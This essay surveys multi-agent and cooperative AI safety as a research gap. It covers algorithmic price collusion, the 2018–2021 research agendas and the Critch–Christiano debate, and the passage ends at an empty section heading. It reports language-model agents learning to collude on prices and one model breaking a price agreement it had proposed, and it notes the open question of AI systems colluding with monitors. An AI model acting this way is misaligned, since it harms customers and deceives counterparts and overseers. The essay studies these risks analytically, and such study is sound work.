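# Multi-agent and cooperative AI safety as a research gap: who named it, who funded it, and whether it closed

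## Multi-agent AI safety and what "neglected" means

Multi-agent AI safety is the part of AI safety that studies harms that arise from interaction among AI systems and would not arise in the same way from one system alone. Since about 2019, researchers have repeatedly argued that work in the field examines systems one at a time and neglects interactions among many systems built and run for different people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, called these risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied".

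German petrol stations offer a measured case from outside the laboratory. Software that sets pump prices by itself became widely available there in 2017. Nobody published which stations had bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain the method. The team looked at how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it answered competitors, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four habits shifted abruptly within four weeks, the station counted as an adopter. About a fifth of stations did. Adoption raised their margins by roughly 15 percent. In places with only two or three stations, margins rose only where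 every station had adopted, and there by almost 40 percent compared with places where none had. (Hammond and colleagues quote lower figures, which come from a 2020 working paper.)

The software probably raised prices by making price cuts unprofitable. A station cuts its price to draw drivers away from the one across the road. German law makes pump prices public, so the rival's software can detect the cut and match it at once. The first station then loses margin without gaining drivers, so stations have less reason to cut and prices settle at a higher level. The data fit this account. Once all the stations in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Drivers paid more even though each program did what its owner had bought it to do. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence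 of anticompetitive behaviour by the fuel brands or software firms, and in most countries a company that independently adopts such software breaks no competition law.

They also do not know whether rival stations used the same product, in which case the vendor's software might have coordinated prices centrally. Simulated markets remove that doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple programs compete on price using Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models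 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds, with a plain-English instruction to maximise long-run profit and no suggestion that they should compete less aggressively. Prices again ended above the competitive level, and a later version of the paper reports the same result for the much newer GPT-5.2.

Not everyone accepts that this is collusion in any interesting sense. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reviews work by several economists showing that learning programs can end up with high prices because they explored too little to find out what a lower price would earn. *Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion*, a literature review on the business site PYMNTS, goes further and says that limits in algorithm design often explain the high prices, and that more sophisticated programs often compete better. The cause makes no difference to the customer, but it matters a lot for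 forecasting, since a harm that comes from crude software should fade as software improves. The GPT-5.2 result is evidence against that hopeful explanation, at least for language models. So is an experiment in which Fish and colleagues reset a market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's own plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, by about 5 percent of the monopoly mark-up, which looks more like strategy than a failure to explore.

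### Agents, principals and three ways to fail

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A petrol station's pricing program is a primitive agent, and the station's owner is its principal. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

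Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. In one test, the team trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which the team took to require pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the two models, which shared the goal of clearing the road, failed to do so in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

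Most encounters between agents acting for different principals are mixed-motive settings, where the agents' goals partly agree and partly clash. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome of such a setting that could have been better for some of the agents without being worse for any. Wars and overfished lakes are both examples. Collusion is cooperation between agents where their designers or society want them to compete, as with the petrol stations.

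Better communication and better reasoning about other agents should reduce miscoordination, and Hammond and colleagues expect general progress in AI to deal with much of it. But conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively, with worse results.

An example shows why faithful agents are not enough. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose Ana and Ben each have such an assistant, and every restaurant has one table left on Saturday. The invented numbers below rate each person's evening from 0 (dinner at home) to 4 (free choice of any restaurant in town until the last minute).

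| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant books all it can |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books one table** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |
| **Ana's assistant books all it can** | Ana 4, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben's assistant books one table, Ana gets 4 if hers books all it can and 3 if it books only one. If both assistants book all they can, they split the tables more or less at random and the restaurants, tired of cancellations, start to charge deposits. Ana then gets 1, but she would get 0 if her assistant booked only one table while Ben's booked all it could. She is therefore better off if her assistant books all it can, whatever Ben's does, and the same is true for Ben. As a result, both assistants book all they can, and Ana and Ben get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both assistants had booked one table.

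Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither assistant disobeyed, lied or made a mistake, and a more devoted assistant would make the same bookings. Single-agent alignment, the work of getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wants, changes nothing in the table. A limit on bookings would change it, as would a way for the two assistants to make a promise that each could rely on. Much of the dispute of 2020 and 2021 was about whether capable assistants would arrange such promises without special research.

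Sellers face the same dilemma, but their customers are better off if it stays unsolved. In the market that Lee simulated, four firms make a product at a cost of 1.00 per unit. If all four charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one firm drops its price to 1.50 while the others hold, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08. If all of them compete, the price falls to 1.33 and each earns only 0.08. The restraint that would rescue Ana and Ben's dinner would be collusion here, and customers, who do not appear in the table, would pay the higher price.

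Language models differ a good deal in how they play this game. Lee used the cheapest current models from four companies and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit they captured without communicating. Markets of Claude agents captured 79 percent, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Models that can communicate may also make a deal and break it. In July 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, and after the others agreed, it promptly charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

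### An old field and a new complaint

Researchers have studied coordination among software agents for decades, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, and *Institutional AI* (2026) traces work on price-setting programs back to studies of electronic commerce in 1999. The claim of neglect is about two narrower gaps. Most safety research deals with the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. And until recently, Hammond and colleagues write, most work on multi-agent systems assumed either pure cooperation, as in a team, or pure competition, as in chess, neither of which describes Ana and Ben's situation.

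They give two good reasons for the lack of attention. Groups of advanced agents were still rare in 2025, and the single-agent problem was far from solved. A researcher could know about the gap and still sensibly work on something else. So "neglected" has to mean more than "few people work on it", and people who use the word have at least four measures in mind.

The simplest way to measure neglect is to add up grants and count researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on AI systems that help people and machines cooperate, started with a $15 million commitment from the donor Macroscopic Ventures. That figure is easy to check but hard to interpret without knowing whether the problem needs a tenth of the sum or a hundred times as much. Headcounts have the same problem, and they also depend on who is counted. An economist who studies pricing software may not appear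 in any census of AI safety.

Counting publications raises the same difficulty. The petrol study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* and the Q-learning experiment in the *American Economic Review*, so a tally of AI safety papers would probably miss both. It would also count an agenda paper that mainly lists problems the same as a paper that solves one.

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defines an area's neglect by how much technical progress it has made relative to how much he thinks it needs, rather than by a count. He sets aside how much "buzz" surrounds the area, though he allows that buzz can predict progress by drawing people in. His measure is the closest to what one wants to know, but also the hardest to check, since two people who agree on every fact about a field can disagree about what it needs. Critch calls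 his own scores "entirely subjective". He also treats neglect and usefulness separately. He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, to no longer be neglected by 2030, yet rated it among the less helpful areas.

As a funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks of a possible project, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It reasons that if several groups are already racing towards a result, they will probably reach it without the Foundation's help, however important it is. Because the test considers future work, a topic with almost no researchers can fail it if companies are about to invest heavily.

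Different measures of neglect give different answers for price collusion. It is hardly neglected by volume of work. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept to about 2015 and describes wide attention since 2020 from academics, the press and regulators. The topic also has funding, and Fish and colleagues thank the US NSF and research programmes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Yet in 2025 Hammond and colleagues could name only a handful of studies of collusion among agents built on language models, and even fewer that proposed a remedy for any kind of collusion, so the area had a long way to go by Critch's measure. The Foundation's test gives different answers for two parts of the topic. Competition authorities have their own reasons to care about prices, so somebody will probably study price collusion anyway. They have much less reason to care whether an AI system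 might collude with another that a developer has assigned to monitor it, although several proposed safety methods depend on the answer.

The same test applies to miscoordination and conflict. A company that runs a hundred agents of its own loses money when they miscoordinate, so it has good reason to fix the problem. When agents from different companies come into conflict, the loss falls on several parties, and none of them alone has the incentive or the authority to pay for a fix. Work on conflict is therefore more likely than work on miscoordination to stay undone without outside support.

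### From a named problem to a changed practice

Neglect can also end in stages. A problem may be named, funded, studied by experiment, given a tested remedy, and acted on in practice, and a field can do very well at the early stages while nothing happens at the later ones. Agenda papers, however many, belong to the first stage. An experiment that demonstrates a failure reaches the third. The fourth requires someone to try a remedy and compare the result with what happens without it. The fifth requires action by someone with power over real systems. For example, a developer might test its models in groups before release and report the results in the system card, which describes such tests, or a regulator might enforce a rule.

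Work on price collusion has advanced further than work on most multi-agent problems. Economists named the problem around 2015, found funders, and had their best-known experiment by 2020. *Institutional AI* later tested ways to stop language models in charge of competing firms from dividing the market. According to Lee's summary, an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the models' instructions did not. This is a real result, though it comes from a simulated market with two firms.

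Legal practice has also advanced, but on a related problem. American courts have heard many suits over pricing software, and the Justice Department has reached settlements with RealPage, whose product helps landlords set rents. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* reports that courts take these claims most seriously when competitors pool confidential data through a shared program. Two programs that use only public prices and separately learn that undercutting is unprofitable do not pool confidential data.

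## 2018 to 2020: the first papers to name the gap

While economists studied pricing software, people who worked on AI safety mostly wrote about one system at a time, asking how to specify its goals, oversee it and switch it off. Between October 2018 and December 2020, researchers published five texts that called this a gap. They were concerned about different dangers, and only one of the texts supported this claim with a count.

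### Failures that no agent causes alone

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, began with a failure that safety researchers already knew well. When a system pushes hard enough on a measure that only approximates what its designers want, the measure stops reflecting what they want. For example, one program that had to produce sorted lists learned to return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Manheim argued that several systems can together cause such a failure when none of them could alone.

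In one of Manheim's models, each agent raises a quantity of its own and cannot see the others'. If X is the sum of these quantities, every agent's real goal is worth a + X up to a threshold T, and a − X beyond it. Manheim's own example is overfishing, which can be illustrated with four fishing fleets and the invented values a = 20 and T = 10. If each fleet catches 2 tonnes, X is 8 and the goal is worth 28. If each raises its catch to 3 tonnes, its own figures show a better season, but X is 12, the fish population collapses and the goal is worth 8. One or two fleets could have made the same increase safely.

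Two pricing programs on Amazon once drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Each program used a simple fixed rule to calculate its price from the other's. If, for example, one charges 1 percent less than its rival and the other charges 30 percent more, every round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29, and a $50 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller set prices by hand.

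Manheim calls such cases accidental steering. He distinguishes them from coordination failures, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, for instance by spending so much on bids for a shared resource that they have little left to use it with. He also describes three kinds of attack, in which an opponent exploits weak spots in a victim's model, feeds the victim false data or hides true data from it, or breaks into the computer the victim runs on.

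Better models of other agents would help only up to a point, which Manheim illustrates with poker. Even without betting, adding a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by more than a thousand. Betting adds a harder problem, because players have to infer what their opponents know from their actions, which may be bluffs. An agent has to simplify, and others can surprise it by doing something its simplified model leaves out.

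Manheim also checked whether remedies proposed for single agents would work when there were several. One was to limit how hard an agent optimises, for example by having it choose randomly among its better options instead of always taking the best. This may keep the agent from exploiting others, but it does not protect it from agents without such a limit. Human oversight was already too slow for many systems. He therefore asked designers to anticipate these failures and build in failsafes, and urged policymakers to be cautious, because he expected the problems to become intractable if people put them off.

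Manheim presented no experiments, and he conceded that the failures so far had been "minimally disruptive". He also accepted the argument that a single dominant AI system would be a more important source of existential risk. He defined a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. This definition leaves out the German petrol stations, which gained from their pricing software at drivers' expense.

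In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against the idea that a single AI system would dominate. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. He complained that safety researchers often assumed a group of rational agents would behave like one big agent, an assumption that game theory does not support. A single agent serving both Ana and Ben would have booked one table for each, but their two rational assistants did not.

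Drexler expected perverse interactions among services to be routine, and he wanted research on when connected services start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. But he mostly welcomed having many services, because competing services can check one another's work. He believed designers could easily prevent collusion, since a service that computes a fixed function cannot negotiate. That argument is harder to apply to agents that can email one another, like the vending-machine models of 2026.

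### Why capable agents might still fight

Jesse Clifton was more worried about deliberate harm than about the accidental harm that Drexler's services mostly do. In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk, then publishing as the Effective Altruism Foundation, began to post his agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The center works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. It held that conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them, was among the most important and most neglected potential causes of such suffering, and cited the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats can be.

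War destroys things, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer, and it is not obvious why very capable agents would fight. The agenda illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory worth d. The first would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose c in the fighting. War is then worth pd − c to the first country and (1 − p)d − c to the second. If they instead let a simulator they both trust award the territory with the same odds, they can expect pd and (1 − p)d, so each is better off by c. With d = 100, p = 0.6 and c = 20, they can expect 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 20. This works even if the territory can't be divided.

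Clifton turned to political science, above all a 1995 article by James Fearon, for reasons why countries fight anyway. One reason is private information. Suppose each country has weapons the other has not seen, so the first puts its chance of winning at 90 percent and the second puts its own at 70 percent. The first will accept nothing below 70 and the second nothing below 50, but they have only 100 to share. They could tell each other what weapons they have, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

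Even countries that agree on the odds may be unable to commit to a settlement. Suppose one country's chance of winning a war will fall from 60 percent to 30 percent by next year. It can get 40 by fighting today, and its rival offers it 60 in return for peace. But next year it could get only 10 by fighting, so the rival could then take back everything above 10. If nothing forces the rival to keep its promise, the weakening country does better to attack now, even though neither side has any secrets.

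More intelligence does not obviously remove either obstacle. Software has one advantage over governments in that its code can be opened to inspection, which might make its promises believable, but also its threats. Carrying out a threat hurts the target and usually the threatener too, and agents that foresee threats have reason to commit early to a hard line. The agenda compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each gains by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window, but they crash if both do it at once.

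Clifton wanted people to study surrogate goals as one remedy. An agent with a surrogate goal commits in advance to respond to threats against something worthless exactly as it would to threats against what it cares about. For example, an assistant might be as willing to pay $1,000 to save one meaningless file as to stop a blackmailer from deleting its owner's photographs. The blackmailer could then just as well threaten the file, and if he carried out the threat, the owner would lose nothing. This only works if the blackmailer believes the assistant will pay for the file, so it depends on credibility, which is also what makes threats dangerous.

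In the agenda, Clifton also called for work on how trained agents behave in social dilemmas, how people react when AI systems they supervise bargain with each other, and which distributions of power are safest. On the last question, he noted that scholars of international relations give a more complicated picture than the intuition that a single dominant actor is safest because it has nobody to fight.

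In a comment under the agenda's preface, the editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, agreed that the agenda dealt with neglected problems and made sense for people who think astronomical suffering is far worse than extinction. For others, he expected different technical research to do more good, because an AI system that does not care about people seemed to him a more likely danger and easier to address with technical work. Another reader replied that many safety proposals keep a human supervisor in the loop. For those proposals, it matters when people come to believe an AI system's commitments, whatever one thinks about astronomical suffering.

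### From one system to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) came to many-agent problems from a more widely shared fear, human extinction, without assuming that a single superintelligent machine would cause it. In one of their scenarios, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. The result is a system that no single team built and nobody can stop.

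"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES) treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. It sorts cases into four types by whether they involve one or several people and one or several AI systems, and each type's label gives the people first. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough to act like one. Ana and Ben's restaurant bookings can illustrate all four types.

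| Type of delegation | Illustration | Research directions in ARCHES |
|---|---|---|
| single/single | Ana has one assistant | 12 |
| single/multi | Ana has one assistant for restaurants and another for trains | 8 |
| multi/single | Ana and Ben share an assistant | 5 |
| multi/multi | Ana and Ben each have an assistant, and the two compete for tables | 4 |

The numbers say little about priorities, since Critch and Krueger list a direction that serves several types only under the simplest of them.

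Critch and Krueger argue against getting single/single delegation right first and leaving the rest for later, because there may be very little time between the two. Suppose a team builds a powerful system and can make it do what the team wants. Outsiders will demand a share of the control because the system affects them so much. The team's members may also disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. In either case, one system comes to serve many people. The team can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do have a strong incentive to build their own. Both of these lead to many people with many systems.

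They derive the "multiplicity thesis" from these four pathways. The thesis is that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for others to share control of it, for somebody to replicate it, or both. This is hard to dispute because it predicts only incentives, which a team with an overwhelming lead might resist. It also doesn't specify how soon those incentives would appear, although the case for starting work early depends on that.

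The thesis's implications depend on how well people would coordinate without new technical tools. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people would manage, as they have before. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and engineers settled the internet's basic protocols in a community with no formal hierarchy. If people can do the same with powerful AI, solving multi/multi problems in advance isn't urgent.

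On the pessimistic view, technology changes too fast for that. In May 2010, competing firms' trading programs helped cause a sudden stock market crash, and in the First World War armies used machine guns and mustard gas before their leaders had developed suitable tactics. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which half of humanity becomes able to think a thousand times faster. This might speed up science and diplomacy, but also pollution and attempts to seize power.

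Critch and Krueger do not choose between these forecasts. They take the precautionary view, as a value judgement, that it is wise to think about multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the answers. They write that a pessimist is most useful when people act on the warning and prevent it from coming true. This position is sensible but gives little guidance on how many researchers should leave single-agent alignment for other work. They also declined to rank their 29 directions. Critch published his own ranking of research areas that November, and people then began to argue seriously about priorities.

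Critch and Krueger did claim that progress on single agents can do harm, which bears directly on research priorities. If a breakthrough lets many companies release systems that each serve one customer well, those systems will interact without their designers having planned for it. Research on single/single delegation helps research on the other types, but it also leads people to deploy systems sooner in a multi/multi world. Society usually learns from premature releases, but it could not learn from one that caused extinction. How much weight this argument deserves depends on whether better alignment would make companies release systems sooner, which Critch and Krueger make plausible but do not measure.

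Their proposals for the multi/multi case range from rules on when an AI project needs outside oversight to what they call human-compatible equilibria, arrangements in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. The mathematics behind the equilibria concerns two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. From the two source codes, it is possible to prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate". Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and if both programs find it, both cooperate. Critch had published a version for programs with limited computing power in 2019.

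Ana's and Ben's assistants could in principle use this method to book one table each, but Ana and Ben could not, because people cannot give each other a readable copy of their minds. Critch and Krueger worried that machines able to prove their trustworthiness to one another would build an economy with no place for people, and they asked for research on how to include people.

### Cooperation as a field of its own

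*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the last of the five texts, proposed that AI researchers make cooperation an explicit goal, alongside safety, fairness and interpretability. Seven of its eight authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, and they wrote more about opportunity than about catastrophe. They defined the new field as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. That includes much work unrelated to AI agents, such as better translation software or tools that might help governments prepare together for the next pandemic.

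"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" sorts research on cooperation by four capacities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A self-driving car needs understanding to tell that a pedestrian looking at her phone has not seen it, and communication to warn the cars behind it of debris on the road. A driver waiting for a parking space would let other cars past if their drivers could commit to not taking the space. Congestion pricing is an institution that could leave all the drivers in a city better off.

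Simple games show why one capacity cannot replace another. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2. Even if both understand this perfectly, going for the stag is worth q − 1.2(1 − q) on average, where q is the chance that the other hunter does the same. This is above 0 only if q is above about 55 percent. Communication solves the problem, because if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes him, both have reason to go for it.

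In the game of chicken, talk is not enough to prevent a crash, because each driver will say he is going straight and neither has to believe the other. If both swerve, they get 1 each. If only one swerves, he gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5, and if neither swerves, both get 0. A device that visibly locks one car's steering prevents the crash, because the other driver then does better to swerve. Dafoe and colleagues use this example to show how commitment can help two parties settle on an outcome. Clifton uses the same idea, with drivers who throw the steering wheel out of the window, to show how a race to commit can end in disaster. Either result is possible in the same game, depending on whether one driver visibly commits before the other does.

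Dafoe and colleagues warned that some capacities for cooperation are close to capacities for coercion, and that a group can use its skill at cooperating to shut others out. They also argued for starting early, because cooperation builds on existing norms and protocols, and a bad convention may be hard to change once many AI systems follow it. In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider scientific readership in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The Cooperative AI Foundation grew out of this agenda.

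### Three motives and one count

The Center on Long-Term Risk later cited both ARCHES and the Cooperative AI agenda as examples of work with motives other than its own. It argued that more cooperative AI systems would be good for everybody who wants to shape the long-run future. That is plausible for avoiding war, but in other cases the motives lead to different priorities. If two AI systems made a lasting peace and divided the Earth's resources between them, leaving nothing for people, Clifton's main worry would be over, while Critch and Krueger's would have come true. If two delivery companies' vehicles failed to form a convoy and wasted some fuel, Dafoe and colleagues would count that as a cooperation problem worth solving, though it threatens nobody's survival.

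The motives also lead to different views on who should control AI. Critch and Krueger wanted rival developers to share control of powerful systems, partly so they would have less reason to race. From Clifton's point of view, each additional party with power might make threats, unless the arrangement for sharing control includes a way to settle disputes.

All five texts complained of neglect, but they based this mostly on their authors' judgement. Manheim wrote that safety researchers gave multi-agent failures no significant attention, and supported this by discussing a few papers on multi-agent learning that did not engage with the safety literature. Drexler and the Center on Long-Term Risk gave no figures either. They may still have been right, since people who work in a small field usually know what their colleagues are writing about, but an outsider cannot check this.

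Critch and Krueger reviewed five research agendas published between 2014 and 2018 and reported that four did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The exception, a 2015 agenda by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touched on the subject in a section on law and ethics. The sample is small, and Critch and Krueger chose it themselves. Their test also concerns the number of people more than the number of AI systems. An agenda could pass by discussing one assistant shared by two people, without mentioning two assistants that compete.

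Only Dafoe and colleagues counted citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems roughly into pure conflict, mixed motives and common interest, then looked at which of these papers different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15 percent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict. The share was 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research.

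The figures support only the narrow claim that machine learning researchers paid unusual attention to games of pure conflict like chess and Go. Dafoe and colleagues suggest a reasonable explanation, which is that two-player games of this kind are much easier to solve. But even in machine learning, about 85 to 90 percent of the citations went to something other than pure conflict. The call to study mixed motives was not new either, as Dafoe and colleagues credit the computer scientist Sarit Kraus with making it in 1997. Most importantly, they counted citations across machine learning as a whole, so the result cannot show what AI safety researchers were working on.

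"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" used an argument rather than a count to claim that alignment research gives relatively low priority to bargaining, trust and commitment. It said that alignment deals with "vertical" problems, in which a person has priority over a machine, whereas the core of Cooperative AI is "horizontal" problems among several principals whose wishes all matter. The claim follows almost from these definitions. Whether the low priority was a mistake depends on how much the horizontal problems would matter once the vertical one was solved, and on whether they would then go away without further work.

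## 2020 to 2021: the dispute over whether single-agent alignment comes first

In November 2020 Critch, who had just spent two years on ARCHES, ranked ten existing research areas by how much they would help with "existential safety", by which he meant preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He said about half his reason for writing was a concern that alignment research would not be enough, because it usually dealt with one person and one AI system.

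### The case for looking beyond alignment

Critch expected companies to pay for research on learning what customers want and on keeping products working when conditions change, because they need both commercially. Once companies could make powerful systems do what a given user wanted, they would be under pressure to sell those systems widely, as ARCHES had argued. Critch called this the "alignment revolution" and expected it to make society much harder to understand. Events would then move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account. He doubted that existing law could manage such an economy. He also thought it a terrible idea to leave the design of the rules to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to check whether the answers made sense.

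Technical researchers could help in advance by making regulation feasible, since legislatures seldom require what looks impossible. Companies can argue that nobody could meet a requirement if the method for meeting it is ten years of research away, but that is harder to argue once researchers have published a method. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, replied under Critch's post that much oversight needs no new science. Makers of medical equipment already have to document every step of development for a regulator, who can keep a product off the market, and governments could ask the same of AI companies.

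The table gives six of Critch's ten areas, scored out of 10. A high neglect score means that progress falls far short of what he thought necessary.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
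| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Computational social choice designs algorithms for group decisions such as votes. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. Of the ten areas, Critch classed only accountability as multi/multi, the setting with many people and many systems, and he said it had very little technical work at its core. He expected all ten to become less neglected by 2030, but accountability more slowly than the areas that companies could use to improve their products.

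Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because of who he expected to use the results, even though he thought most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries came from the complexity of multi-agent systems. He thought the most likely users were companies that wanted to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, and that better methods would help them do so even if the fleets were dangerous to everybody else. He had a higher opinion of research on how separately trained agents can learn to cooperate in competitive tasks, which might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. He still gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 6 out of 10 for educational value, because people who work in it see directly how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

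Critch used arithmetic to explain how demanding safety becomes at scale. Suppose AI systems do something consequential a million times, such as taking over a task from a person, upgrading another system or dealing with a stranger's agent. If each operation is safe with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are safe with probability p^1,000,000. For that probability to reach just 55 percent, each operation must be about 99.99994 percent safe, which allows about six failures in ten million. At 99.9999 percent, the chance that all million operations are safe drops to 37 percent. Ordinary testing cannot establish such figures. A system that fails on average once in a thousand operations still has a 37 percent chance of passing a thousand tests in a row.

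This arithmetic is a good reason to worry about scale, but not a reason to favour multi-agent research in particular. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI systems from human preferences, made this point in the comments. He wrote that the goal of robustness research, which Critch had put at the bottom of his list, is basically to find out whether a system will keep a property that people can only test beforehand.

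### What would be left to solve?

Christiano mainly asked what technical problem would remain once single-agent alignment worked. Firms and governments already let many people act together, and a technique that makes an AI system serve one person could also make it serve an organisation. Systems that represent individuals could deal with one another in markets and democracies, as people do now. In Ana and Ben's case, a booking site could limit each customer to one table, which requires no new branch of AI research.

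Christiano argued that if society became too complicated to follow, people would need AI systems that represented their interests well in understanding and changing it, and that building such systems was a single-agent alignment problem. He considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could work on, but did not think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

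Critch answered in 2021 that giving everybody a more powerful agent does not automatically make society healthier, and might speed it towards a destructive outcome. He argued that an AI system also has to fit into society, which means people who do not own it need to be able to see what it is doing, and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over it, and competitors will feel pressure to respond. Critch wanted designers to build in these features from the start, rather than rely on a loyal system to add them later if its user turned out to need them. He thought problems of this kind were more likely to cause existential failure than systems misaligned with their users or creators.

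Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how alignment research affects the release of new systems. Critch assumed companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research mainly brings releases forward and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product gains one point of reliability and one point of speed each year. A company that behaves as Critch expects releases it at 6 points of reliability, and one that behaves as Christiano expects releases it when reliability and speed total 12 points, so both release it after six years. If research doubles the yearly gain in reliability, Critch's company releases the product after three years, still with 6 points of reliability, and Christiano's releases it after four years, with 8. Both releases come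 earlier, but only Christiano's company releases a more reliable product. Neither man offered data on how companies decide when to release, and Critch later said that confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information.

Rohin Shah, the newsletter editor who had questioned the priority of Clifton's agenda, found a tension in Critch's ranking, because the two lowest-ranked fields, preference learning and robustness, would supply much of what Critch wanted technical research to deliver. The public states its demands on AI in ordinary words, such as "be fair" or "don't deceive people". To meet one, engineers have to work out which behaviour satisfies it, train a system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The training draws on something very close to preference learning, and the last step is robustness research.

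In a newsletter summary that he also posted under Critch's ranking, Shah wrote that he thought the core disagreement was about the relative size of the risks. He had put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at only 10 percent, even if people concerned about the long-run future did nothing to prevent it, because companies had strong incentives to avoid one. He and Critch might therefore agree about incentives, but Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would cope with the remaining risks.

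Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, compared two dangers. If single-agent alignment falls behind AI's abilities, the future may contain virtually nothing that people value. If it keeps up but alignment with society as a whole does not, a small minority may gain absolute power, or factions may go to war. In Kosoy's view, which danger deserves more work depends on how fast each kind of research advances by default, how hard each is, and how bad life would be for people outside the ruling minority. It also depends on whether one kind has to wait for the other. For example, a commenter called Nisan pointed out that an agent must be able to do what one person wants before it can help two people draw up a contract within a policy written by a third. Kosoy was not convinced that these factors supported Critch's priorities, and asked for more detailed arguments about them. The discussion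 produced few numbers for any of them.

### Disaster without a culprit

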